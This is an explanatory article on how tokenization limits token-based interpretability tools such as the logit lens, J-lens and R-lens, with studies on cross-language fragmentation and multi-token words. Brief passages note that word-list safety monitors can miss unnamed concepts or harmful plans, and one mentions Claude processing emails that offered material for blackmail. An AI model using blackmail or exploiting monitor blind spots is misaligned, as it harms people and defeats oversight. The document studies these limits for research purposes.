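# How tokenization constrains the concepts interpretability tools can represent

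## How text becomes tokens and how tools read a model's activations

Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a trained AI model to find out what the model represents and how it arrives at its output. Many interpretability tools for language models take the model's internal state at one point in a text and return a ranked list, such as "basketball", "sport", "player". Each entry is a token, which is a piece of text from the fixed vocabulary the model uses to read and write. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. Most common English words have their own token, but two-word names usually do not, and neither do most long inflected words in Turkish. In some vocabularies, no Odia word has its own token. A model may handle the concepts behind such words and names well even when a tool that outputs only single tokens cannot name them. How often that happens depends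 first on how the vocabulary is built.

### Building a vocabulary

Around 2015, neural translation systems used a list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any word outside it. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) proposed breaking rare words into smaller units, found with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm from 1994. Most current language models use some form of BPE.

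The algorithm starts with single characters as its tokens. It counts every pair of adjacent tokens in a training corpus, joins the most common pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want. For example, a corpus of fourteen words might contain "train" five times, "rain" four times, "trail" three times and "ran" twice.

| Merge | Commonest pair | Count | New token | How the four words now split |
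|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + a | 14 | ra | t·ra·i·n, ra·i·n, t·ra·i·l, ra·n |
| 2 | ra + i | 12 | rai | t·rai·n, rai·n, t·rai·l, ra·n |
| 3 | rai + n | 9 | rain | t·rain, rain, t·rai·l, ra·n |
| 4 | t + rain | 5 | train | train, rain, t·rai·l, ra·n |

The vocabulary now holds ten tokens, the six letters and the four merged pieces. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. "Train" becomes one token. "Trail", which is rarer in the corpus, becomes three, and "tail", an ordinary English word that isn't in the corpus, stays as four letters. The merges depend only on frequency, so "rai" stays in the vocabulary even though it means nothing in English.

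Real tokenizers usually start from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters, or use those bytes only for characters they otherwise lack (byte fallback). Either way, they can encode any text, but they need more tokens for scripts that were scarce in their training corpus. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a character in most Indian scripts three. If no merge ever joined those three bytes, each character becomes three tokens. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, found this problem with Odia, a language of eastern India, in Tekken, the tokenizer of the French company Mistral. None of Tekken's 131,000 tokens are from the Odia script, so it splits a 37-character sentence into 99 tokens, compared with 21 for Shravan's tokenizer of the same size. Shravan developed the tokenizer that did better, but anyone can check Tekken's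 public vocabulary to confirm that the Odia tokens are missing.

A second cause is the splitting rule applied before BPE begins. It cuts the text into chunks, mostly at spaces, and BPE cannot merge across a cut. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite*, "New York" therefore cannot become one token in most tokenizers, however common it is. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) presents one of the exceptions. It also describes how the splitting rule that GPT-2 introduced treats the vowel signs of Indic scripts as non-letters and cuts words apart at them. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) measured the effect by training two tokenizers on the same corpus, with splitting rules that differed in one character class. Nepali fell from 4.78 tokens per word to 1.58, while English barely changed, from 1.28 to 1.30, so the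 splitting rule accounted for much of Nepali's high token count.

### The same sentence in several languages

The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) gives token counts for one sentence, "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please", in seven languages. In English every word and punctuation mark is one token:

I · would · like · to · buy · a · train · ticket · to · Tokyo · , · please · .

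| Language | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Mandarin | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| French | 19 | 20 | 15 |
| Japanese | 28 | 22 | 17 |
| Russian | 28 | 27 | 14 |
| Arabic | 34 | 32 | 19 |

Verb endings add tokens even in French, which shares English's alphabet and has plenty of text online. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "voudrais" ("would like") into roughly v · oud · rais.

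Turkish and Finnish stack far more endings on a stem than French does. *VerChol* (2026) gives the Turkish word "anlayabildiklerimizden", "from the things we were able to understand", which a grammarian would divide into six meaningful parts:

anla (understand) · yabil (be able) · dik (makes a noun) · ler (plural) · imiz (our) · den (from)

One stem can take so many combinations of endings that most of the resulting forms are rare, and rare forms do not get their own tokens. BPE also does not reliably split words at the boundaries between their meaningful parts. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) scored how well token boundaries match these boundaries. For Finnish, the tokenizers of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 scored only 0.29 and 0.32, while the best scores in other languages reach 1.

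For a non-Latin script, *Comparative analysis of subword tokenization approaches for Indian languages* (2025) prints a whole Hindi sentence about rats that used to be diabetic. The clause "who are not diabetic" splits like this under WordPiece, a close relative of BPE:

जो · मधु · मेह · ग्रस्त · नहीं · हैं

Almost every word stays whole because the tokenizer was used for Hindi translation. The exception is मधुमेह ("diabetes"), which both WordPiece and BPE split in two. The first half, मधु, is itself the Hindi word for "honey".

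### How uneven current vocabularies are

This splitting, or fragmentation, is usually measured in tokens per word. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) compared the 24 official languages of the European Union. English, Spanish, French, German and a few others had 1.4 to 1.9 tokens per word, while Finnish, Hungarian, Greek, Maltese and the Baltic languages had 2.6 to 3.1. The pattern across languages was nearly the same for every company's tokenizer.

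Token counts vary more widely among African languages. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) ran eleven tokenizers on professional translations of the same sentences, so differences in content could not affect the counts. Swahili and Zulu are written in the Latin alphabet, Amharic in the Ethiopic script, and some related West African languages in N'Ko.

| Tokens per word | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
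|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Swahili | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Zulu | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Amharic | 11.9 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| N'Ko | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 7.5 |

(English comes out lower here than in the European study because the two used different texts and different definitions of a word, so figures are safe to compare only within a study.)

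Newer vocabularies have narrowed the gap, but unevenly. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and used far more multilingual text. The average for African languages fell from 3.27 times the English figure to 2.46 times, with most of the gain coming from Amharic and its neighbour Tigrinya. Between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average fell from 3.31 to 2.70. N'Ko did not improve in either case. Newer models also don't always use fewer tokens. Hakimov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 uses about 50% more tokens per word than the median model, and 92% more in German.

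The languages themselves do not determine any of this. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model built for Tamil first, whose vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, a third the size of GPT-5's, brings Tamil prose to 1.55 tokens per word. But 14% of its token boundaries in Tamil fall inside what a reader would see as a single letter, so a low token count does not guarantee readable tokens. Some inequality may also remain when languages are treated equally. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) trained a separate tokenizer for each language in the same way and still found differences in compression. Giving every tokenizer a larger vocabulary did not remove these differences, but choosing the vocabulary size for each language or allowing merges across spaces reduced them.

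For a tool that outputs single tokens, the share of words that have their own token matters more than the average. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that share for Nepali typed in lower-case Latin letters: 31% of running words with Gemma 2's tokenizer, and 19 to 22% with those of Llama and Qwen. Such a tool therefore could not return seven or eight words in ten.

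### From token to activation to score

A tokenizer turns text into a sequence of whole numbers, one for each token. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table. That row is a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position, a layer computes a new vector from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the vector already there. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation.

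After the last layer the model has to turn an activation back into text. It does so with the unembedding matrix, written W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. *JLence*, an open-source reimplementation of one of the tools below, gives the step as a formula:

scores = W_U · norm(h_L)

Here h_L is the activation after the last layer, and "norm" rescales it to a standard size. The multiplication compares the activation with every row of the matrix and gives one score per token, which is higher when the row and the activation point the same way. Another function turns the scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-5's vocabulary produces 200,019 scores, but none is for "New York", so the model writes "New" first and "York" in the next round.

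The middle layers have no such restriction. Much of the field uses the working assumption that a model stores a concept as a direction in its activations, so an activation contains the concept to the extent that it points in that direction. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the two names, then uses the combination to retrieve information about the man. Because the vocabulary has no "Michael Jordan" token, W_U has no row for that name, and the direction for the man need not match any of the rows it does have.

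### Four families of tools

A lens performs the last step early, converting an activation from a middle layer into scores over the vocabulary. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies W_U unchanged. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that this assumes the middle layers already use the final layer's coordinates. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), from July 2026, corrects for changes between layers by using the average effect of an activation on present and later outputs, but its results are still tokens. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a public demonstration, also lets users intervene on the model, and each of its input fields takes one vocabulary token.

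Steering means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, a researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction that represents a concept. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. The direction can come from comparing activations on contrasting texts. It can also come from the vocabulary, but only if the concept has a token.

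A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector and nearly all the strengths f are zero. Each direction d, together with its strength, is a feature. The SAE doesn't name its features, so a language model usually reads the texts that activate each feature most and writes a label for it. The label can be a phrase of any length, but it depends heavily on which texts the labelling model received.

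A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. It often consists of one direction and a threshold. A probe doesn't need a vocabulary, but researchers must decide beforehand which concept to look for and collect examples of it.

### Absent, unnamed or misnamed

When one of these tools doesn't report a concept, the concept may be absent, unnamed or misnamed. It is absent if the model has never learned it or is not using it here, and the tool is then correct not to report it. It is unnamed if the activation carries it but the tool has no entry for it. It is misnamed if the tool reports it under the wrong name. A lens that returned मधु on the Hindi sentence above might have picked up the first half of the Hindi word for "diabetes", but an English-speaking analyst with a dictionary would write down "honey". A safety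 monitor that checks for certain words will miss an unnamed concept, and a misnamed one can cause either a missed alarm or a false one.

The evidence so far suggests that a model can know a language well even when its tokenizer splits the words into many pieces. Somide found practically no correlation (r = 0.04) between fragmentation and GPT-4o's accuracy on three benchmarks in 15 African languages. The model averaged 59% in Amharic, which takes more than seven times as many tokens as English, but only 37% in Wolof, which takes one and a half times as many, probably because it had seen so little Wolof. This does not show that fragmentation is harmless, because 15 languages is a small sample and, as Somide acknowledges, the amount of training text confounds the comparison. Hakimov and colleagues found something similar in Maltese, which takes about three tokens per word. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0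 in their dialogue games in Maltese and 91.8 in English. A model that can play word games and negotiate in Maltese has the concepts it needs to do so, even if those concepts don't appear in a list of its tokens.

Telling whether a concept is absent or only unnamed therefore requires a second method. One option is to observe the model's behaviour, as in the Maltese games. Another is to check whether a probe detects the concept in the same activations, though a probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Steering can then show that the model uses the concept, if removing the probe's direction from the activations changes what the model does.

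## What a token-indexed readout can and cannot name

Of the four kinds of tool, lenses have the most rigid output. A lens produces a token-indexed readout, a description of an activation whose possible entries are the tokens of the vocabulary. Whatever the activation contains, the lens scores the same fixed set of tokens, and the analyst reads the highest-scoring ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the J-lens, notes that researchers also use token-indexed readouts to label SAE features and check steering vectors by the tokens they promote.

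### Three ways to compute the scores

The logit lens uses the formula for the model's last step, with the activation h_ℓ from layer ℓ in place of h_L:

scores = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, applied the logit lens to GPT-2 with a sentence about the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Early layers gave plausible but wrong next words. The right word typically appeared around the middle layers and became more probable in later ones. A poor result is harder to interpret because, as Kongmanee points out, the layer may still contain the answer in a form the lens does not pick up.

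The tuned lens, from 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

scores = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Researchers train the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ until the scores match the model's final output as closely as possible. That makes the tuned lens the best of the three at predicting the next token. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the eventual answer and leave out the steps that led there. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the trained matrix hardly changed the activation. The better predictions came almost entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

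The J-lens uses a measured correction instead of a trained one. Suppose a researcher changes one number in h_ℓ by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that token position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix of all such effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final activation per unit of change in the j-th number of h_ℓ. The J-lens averages these matrices over starting positions t, over the same and later positions t′, and over about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

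J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h_ℓ as it is, the formula becomes the logit lens. The averaging matters because the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to call for. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues actually stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

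One prompt required the model to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network.

### The J-space

Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives a matrix with one row per token, and each row is a direction in the activations of layer ℓ. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) rank each token w by d_w · h_ℓ, the dot product of the token's direction and the activation. They fold a learned rescaling into d_w.

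Gurnee and colleagues use these directions to define the J-space, the set of all points that are a sum of a few token directions with no negative weights:

c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_k d_k, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually no more than 25

The J-space is a collection of cones, one for each choice of k tokens. It is not a linear subspace, because the sum of two of its points can require more than k directions, up to 50. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Yet swapping this component of a concept changed which item Claude named far more often than swapping the much larger remainder. Much of the remainder supports routine work such as parsing, so it isn't simply a store of unnamed concepts.

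### Why some concepts have no entry

The argument that a token-indexed readout must leave some concepts unnamed has three premises:

1. The readout can return only entries of the vocabulary.
2. Models use some concepts that no single entry names.
3. Naming a concept as a unit means returning one entry that stands for it.

It follows that the readout cannot name those concepts as units, even when the activation contains them.

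The readout can name only vocabulary entries because W_U has no other rows. Whether models use concepts that have no token is an empirical question. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and reviewed the J-lens paper at Anthropic's request, gives the number 22 as a likely example in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. Many tokenizers split 22 into two digits, but a model that reaches it partway through a calculation probably has a direction for it.

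Gurnee and colleagues accept that the J-lens is limited to concepts with single-token names. Their example is "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model reads, which appears in the J-lens as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection". They suspect this limit explains some of the cases where editing a token direction failed to change the model's answer. They also warn that a harmful plan may not show up clearly if its key concept has no single token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens and the tuned lens have the same restriction.

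The vocabulary determines which concepts have an entry. Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, has many Chinese tokens, and some cover a whole phrase, such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found this token and three similar ones in J-lens readouts of Qwen 3.6 27B. The tokens appeared at ambiguous sentences, for example at the end of a line of verse that reads like prose until the line breaks. Subtracting their directions made the model worse at working out the context, although the researchers call these results preliminary. Nanda suspects that English-centred models have similar internal states that the J-lens cannot display, because no English token means "what does it mean".

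### Joining the pieces by eye

An analyst who sees "prompt" and "injection" in the same list will probably combine them into "prompt injection". Nanda suspects a language model could do the same if given the top ten J-lens tokens from every position. But this is an easy case, because both parts are whole English words and both appear in the list.

When a concept's name spans several tokens, the readout often shows only the first one. Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens while Claude processed emails that gave it material for blackmail, and the top entries included "black" and "ext", presumably the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". On a prompt that required the concept of photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot". Gong and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a description of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and "black" ranked eighth. An analyst who has read the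 prompt can guess "black hole", but without the prompt, "black coffee" fits equally well. A monitor that checks for listed words does not make such inferences.

The J-lens is probably biased toward first pieces because it measures how an activation affects what the model is likely to write, and the model has to write "black" before "hole" becomes likely. Gurnee and colleagues also could not simply compute a Jacobian for a whole phrase, because the probability of the later tokens depends on the earlier ones, which the model would have to produce first. Averaging the scores of a word's pieces did not help, and the J-lens's success still fell sharply as words got longer.

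### Reaching a concept without naming it

A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has numbers. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the token directions typically span the whole space, so a weighted sum of them can exactly match any activation. In that sense, token directions can represent any concept. But many different sums equal the same activation, and most of them would mean nothing to a reader.

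A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and three of the token directions were:

black = (2, 0, 1), hole = (0, 2, 1), coffee = (1, 1, 0)

Suppose also that the model represents the astronomical object as (0, 0, 3). The three tokens can reach it:

1.5 · black + 1.5 · hole − 3 · coffee = (0, 0, 3)

Nobody would recognise a black hole in a combination of "black", "hole" and a large negative weight on "coffee". The J-space excludes such combinations because it allows only nonnegative weights, but this means it cannot represent the activation exactly. With these three tokens, the closest combination it allows is half of "black" plus half of "hole", or (1, 1, 1), which captures a third of the activation's squared length.

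A simpler idea is to represent the phrase as a sum of directions. Here "black" plus "hole" gives (2, 2, 2). Gong and colleagues point out that "hole black" then gets the same vector, and taking the mean doesn't help. Order matters more in pairs such as "guest house" and "house guest".

Each score is a dot product, so the score for the sum always equals the sum of the two token scores and also adds no information to them. The next table compares two activations, again invented, one from a sentence about a black cat next to a hole in a fence and one from a text about astronomy.

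| Activation (invented) | Score for "black" | Score for "hole" | Score for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat, hole in a fence: (2, 2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Astronomical black hole: (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The cat gets the higher "black hole" score. The direction (0, 0, 1) would separate the two activations correctly, with scores of 0 and 3, but nothing about the tokens "black" and "hole" would lead a researcher to it. Methods for reading whole phrases have to find such a direction some other way.

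Gong and colleagues tested how well a word's pieces predict its J-lens direction in five real models. They took 500 words that have their own token in all five, so each word's direction was known, and split each word into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". The average of the two pieces was closest to the correct word's direction in 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% for guessing. In Gemma 3 12B, the average did worse than the first piece alone (23% against 29%). The pieces are therefore a useful but unreliable clue. Names may well be harder than words like "airport", since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone has anything to do with basketball.

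### Concepts without their relations

Even if the vocabulary had an entry for every phrase, a readout would show which concepts are present but not how they are connected, another limitation that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Given "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can infer the connection from knowing how many legs a spider has. General knowledge doesn't help with "user", "developer" and "deceive". The model might be reading about a user who deceives a developer or the reverse, and it might be planning a deception or declining to take part in one.

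Gurnee and colleagues think it is plausible that models encode such roles and relations in a form that a flat list cannot show. Adding entries for whole clauses would help only if someone had thought of the right clause in advance, and the number of possible clauses is unlimited.

### How reliable the lenses are for concepts that have a token

If a lens often misses concepts that have a token, tokenization may not be the reason a name is missing from its readout. Gurnee and colleagues tested for such misses with six kinds of prompt, each requiring an intermediate concept that has its own token but appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered more of these concepts than the other two lenses on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was small for factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed idea, but large for prompts in several languages, arithmetic,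 rhymes and misspelled words.

An independent attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, checking how high each lens ranked the token that the model itself predicted next. The J-lens did worse in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the original paper, Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses they compared at predicting the next token. They considered this a feature because the lens is meant to show what the model is working with, not what it will write next.

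The GPT-2 test's second result is more of a problem for the J-lens. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which should be its strength. But the test used very small models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The test also didn't look for unspoken intermediate concepts, which the J-lens is mainly meant to find.

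The same experiment showed that in GPT-2 small, both lenses add a fixed amount to each token's score, and this amount correlates with how common the token is (r = 0.66). Common tokens therefore tend to rank higher whatever the activation contains. This bias matters for multi-token concepts because pieces of rare names and of words in languages with little coverage would probably rank lower.

The J-lens did slightly better than the logit lens on a larger model, Minerva-7B. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two by counting answers that the model represented but suppressed. The J-lens found a few more at every depth, for example 25 against 21 in the later middle layers. For a question about the Mona Lisa, it already returned the names of rival painters at 16% of the model's depth, where the logit lens returned nothing related. From 64% onward, the two lenses gave almost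 the same results at that position.

In roughly the first third of a model, the J-lens's readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing to read or the lens misses what they contain. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) argue in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* that the lens fails to read what is there. Computing a Jacobian means working backward from the last layer, and they suspected that errors build up in the process. Their R-lens keeps the J-lens formula but simplifies the backward calculation where such errors are likely, for example by treating the number that "norm" divides by as a constant.

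In the sentence "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at the token "Jordan" in layer 4, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 20. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first in layer 4, but the J-lens never showed it there. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

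Clearer readouts do not prove that the model uses these directions, so Blank and colleagues removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the activations on 30 questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. Thirty questions is a small set, but the result supports their view that early layers contain usable concepts that the J-lens misses. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching J-lens and R-lens pairs for eight models, so other researchers can check the result. However, the R-lens does not remove the single-token limit.

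*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines the mathematics of the J-lens. The relation between an activation and the model's later states is curved, and the J-lens summarises it with a single slope by averaging the slopes at all the points the model visits. Ordinary regression would instead fit the best straight line through those points. A known theorem guarantees that the two slopes agree if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), but otherwise they can differ widely.

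Suppose the output is the cube of a single activation. If the activation follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the slope of the best-fit line are both 3. If the activation is always either −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fit line has a slope of 1.

Yan and colleagues treat the gap between the Jacobian and the regression slope as bias. In Qwen3-8B, both this gap and the error that any straight line would make were larger in earlier layers, which is consistent with the noisy readouts there. But Nanda's review gives a reason to prefer the Jacobian. Regression captures what usually follows when an activation contains "basketball", including ideas that later layers will add, whereas the Jacobian captures what a slightly stronger "basketball" would make the model more likely to say, which is closer to what the activation contains now. This would explain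 why the tuned lens, which also fits a line to the output, tends to show the model's final answer instead of intermediate ideas. The error from fitting a straight line to a curve remains a problem whichever slope is used.

They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Most of these pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours, and the rest involve a few positions that affect many others or are affected by many. Building the lens from only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions improved its readouts considerably. A lens that mostly reflects short-range effects may favour the next piece of a word over the pieces after it, which would make the fragment problem worse, though this is a conjecture.

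Some J-lens readouts make no sense to researchers, even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the cause could be noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise, but they haven't measured how common each is. Their test on longer words helps separate noise from missing names. Noise should affect short and long words about equally, but the J-lens did well on single-token concepts and much worse on those with several tokens. A method that reads whole words did about equally well at every length on the same prompts, so the longer concepts were readable.

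## Where a model holds a word or name that spans several tokens

Even a tool that could return whole words would have to read activations at the right token position. A four-token word has four positions, each with its own activations, and its meaning might be at any of them. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n · ort · he · astern. None of these pieces relates to north or east, so the model has to combine them somewhere to use the word correctly.

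*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models learn an implicit vocabulary that maps groups of tokens to units of meaning. Its entries can be words, names such as "Neil Young", or idioms such as "break a leg". Unlike the tokenizer's vocabulary, it isn't written down anywhere, so researchers have to infer it from activations.

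When a word or name spans several tokens, the model most likely represents the whole at the last one. At "Space", the model has not read the next token, so it usually can't tell whether the text is about the Space Needle or a space station. Earlier research found that facts about the Space Needle were concentrated at "le", the last token of "Needle".

### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues first tested whether the last position keeps a record of the tokens before it. They trained probes on single activations from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one. They then tested the probes on names in factual prompts that the models completed correctly (about 5,000 prompts for Llama 2).

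Contrary to what Feucht and colleagues expected, probes at the last token of a name rapidly lost the ability to identify the preceding tokens and even the current one. According to their project page, this happened at around layer 10 of 32. In "Star Wars", the tokens became hard to recover at "Wars" but not at "Star". The last tokens of ordinary multi-token words from Wikipedia showed the same pattern.

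The researchers call this token erasure and interpret it as a side effect of the model replacing the pieces with the word. The word's meaning appears to survive, since *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that representations composed from a word's pieces preserve information about its meaning in every layer, such as whether that meaning follows from the pieces.

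Feucht and colleagues turned the pattern into an erasure score for any group of tokens. They measured how far the probe's probability for the correct token drops between layer 1 and layer 9. Drops for tokens inside the group raise the score, and drops for tokens outside it lower the score:

score = (sum of drops inside − sum of drops outside) / (2n + 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the group. Each position contributes two drops, for the two tokens before it, and the last position contributes one more for itself. For "Star Wars" in the phrase "the film Star Wars", with invented numbers, the calculation is:

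| Activation at | Token to identify | Drop | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Wars | 0.8 | for |
| Wars | Star | 0.7 | for |
| Wars | film | 0.1 | against |
| Star | film | 0.1 | against |
| Star | the | 0.0 | against |

The score is (1.5 − 0.2) / 5 = 0.26. To list a model's implicit vocabulary, the researchers scored every sequence of tokens in a document, then repeatedly kept the highest-scoring sequence that didn't overlap with any already kept, until they had covered the document. If a sequence appeared more than once, they averaged its scores.

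Searching for erasure in 500 Wikipedia articles produced about 1,800 entries for Llama 2, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. But the search found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of about 900 entries were words or names, although some others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists". Erasure is therefore good evidence that models merge tokens, but a poor way to find out which words a particular model holds as units.

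### Decoding the whole word

Erasure shows that a word's pieces become hard to recover, but not what replaces them. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in *From Tokens to Words*. They first trained a classifier to distinguish real words from nonwords made by shuffling tokens between words. In Llama 2 7B, it reached 89% accuracy at the last token but only 61% at the token before, so the difference between words and nonwords appears when the word is complete.

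A lens cannot return a multi-token word, so one study used Patchscopes, a method that has a model generate text from one of its own activations. The study took the activation from a word's last token and inserted it in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". It counted the word as decoded if the model then generated every token of the word.

The method decoded 64% of multi-token words from activations in layers 5 to 7. Most words that could be decoded first appeared after three to five layers, though some took up to 15. The method decoded 77.4% of the words in at least one layer, even though the model had never received such activations as input during training.

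A successful repetition does not quite prove that the model has merged the tokens, because an activation that only listed them in order would produce the same result. Token erasure makes such a list less likely, at least in the layers where probes can no longer recover the tokens.

### Is the missing 23% a gap in the model or in the decoder?

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the undecoded words may be missing from the model's implicit vocabulary, and some of their results support this. The real words that their classifier labelled as nonsense were often rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". When they used the same decoding method to find new entries for Llama 2's vocabulary, it decoded 73% of the multi-token words they tried from Wikipedia, 58% from biomedical abstracts and only 16% from Arabic Wikipedia. Llama 3 and Yi also had higher overall decoding rates than Llama 2, as expected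 if better models have larger implicit vocabularies.

But the decoder must cause some of the failures. The model has to accept an activation from a middle layer as if it were an input, then spell the word exactly, and it could fail at either step with a word it knows. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that decoding generally worked better in larger models of the Qwen 3.5 family, except for the 4-billion-parameter model. They suspect that this model tended to start "thinking" in text instead of repeating the word. If so, its failures are weak evidence of which words it has.

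Kaplan and colleagues also tested words that Llama 2 certainly has. They took words with their own token, split them artificially (for example, "cats" into ca · ts), and checked whether the activation at the last piece was closest to the original word's input vector. It was in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. The test failed for the remaining 7%, so some failures occur even when the model has the word. Subtracting this 7% from the 23% would not give the share of words the model lacks, because the two tests used different decoders and words with their own token are more common.

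The 23% is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of words that Llama 2 7B does not assemble at the last token. Asking the model to define the undecoded words could narrow the estimate, since correct definitions would suggest that the decoder had failed to read words the model had assembled.

### Words split in unfamiliar places

A tokenizer always splits a given word in the same way, but researchers can bypass it and feed the model a different split. This should badly disrupt a model that depends on the exact tokens it saw in training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models this way on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the average share of normal performance that each model kept.

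| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Base models, which have not had instruction training, responded with gibberish to text split into characters. But the base version of Llama 3.1 correctly repeated unusually split words 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the instruction-tuned version (92.0%). Both versions were close to chance at telling such words from real misspellings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions recognise the word but treat it as a typo, and that the base model then imitates the typos. Testing for a concept by looking at a model's output can therefore miss a concept the model has.

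*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the original tokens inside models that received text one character at a time. It compared each activation with the model's input vectors and counted a token as recovered if it ranked in the top five at any position. At the best layer, the share of tokens recovered was about 96% in Gemma 2 9B, 56% to 71% in Llama 3.2 3B and 51% to 55% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

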